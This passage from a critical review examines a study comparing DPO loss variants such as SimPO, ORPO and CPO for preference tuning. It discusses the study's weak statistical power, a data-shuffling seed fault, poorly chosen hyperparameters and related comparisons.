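| "RDPO" | 46.79% | 2.47 | 0.08 | −6.4 to +0.5 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | below 0.0001 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, and no other variant differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

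The experiment is too small to support this. With five runs per loss and a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, a measured gap must reach roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test, and a true gap must be 7 or 8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap, but that can't be right, because ORPO's 4.1-point gap failed the test.

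The results would also fail an equivalence test like Yuan's with a limit of one point, because none of the intervals lies entirely within one point of zero. The interval for CPO runs from one point worse than DPO to 4.6 points better, and 16 of the 19 measured differences are larger than one point.

A software fault makes the results even harder to interpret. The tool that shuffles the training data used its default seed in every run, so runs that should have differed used the data in the same order. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Those runs should also have the same accuracy, because Li tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Yet the reported standard deviations are above zero for all 20 loss functions. It is unclear how many independent runs each average includes.

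Li corrected the fault and reran five methods with three seeds each, but not CPO, ORPO or DPOP. In the corrected runs, DPO averaged 49.1% and IPO 52.2%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run. These results give some reason to think that the loss does matter on this task.

Li defends the use of default settings as realistic, but they were a poor choice for SimPO, which ran with β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. With β at 0.1, SimPO reaches its margin only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes a typical rejected token about 150 times less likely than a typical chosen one. With β at 2.5, a difference of 0.2 is enough. SimPO's collapse on this small model may therefore be due to the settings.

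Li describes the "RDPO" loss as a "robust divergence penalty" and groups it with alternative divergences, with no mention of length. It is therefore probably not the length-regularised R-DPO, in which case the experiment provides no evidence on adding a length term.

### A pattern in the ranking

Li sorted the variants by features such as their divergence measure or weighting scheme and found no family that did consistently well. However, the three variants that protect the chosen response all ranked in the top six of 19. ORPO and CPO, which have a supervised term, came first and sixth, and DPOP, which penalises a drop in the chosen response's probability, came second. If all the variants were equally good, the chance of all three ranking in the top six would be about one in 50.

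This is only a hint, given the doubts about the runs. But it agrees with the earlier pattern that a supervised term helps when DPO does worse than imitation. In Li's corrected runs, SFT scored 54.4%, 5.3 points above DPO. (SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO learned from the model's own, so the two did not see the same data.)

Li's other main result is that rankings change with model size. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SimPO rose from last to first, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Those scores count an answer only if its format is exactly right. When Li accepted the correct number in any format, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. The reversal seems to reflect formatting at least as much as mathematics. Li did not run CPO, ORPO or DPOP at this size.

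### Other comparisons

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment than Li's, comparing 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, or about 200 per algorithm. That leaves far more room for tuning than five runs with default settings. As Li points out, the experiment used a single model size, so its ranking may not hold at other sizes.

Work on specific tasks also gives some support to plain DPO. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted Llama 2 7B to write product reviews and other texts in a particular user's style. In preliminary tests on Amazon reviews, plain DPO was more stable than its variants and at least competitive in quality, so they used it for all their main experiments. The variants probably included Contrastive Preference Optimization, although their list of DPO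 variants cites the 2017 paper on Constrained Policy Optimization, presumably because the two methods share an abbreviation.

The choice of pairs made a much bigger difference. Jin and colleagues first used the user's real text as the chosen response and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. On writing abstracts, DPO with these pairs scored 0.25 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own text, while SFT alone scored 0.37. They then sampled ten candidates from the fine-tuned model and paired those that differed clearly in quality but the model did not yet rank confidently. With the same DPO loss, the score rose to 0.45. Part of that gain may come from the metric, since they also used ROUGE to judge the candidates.
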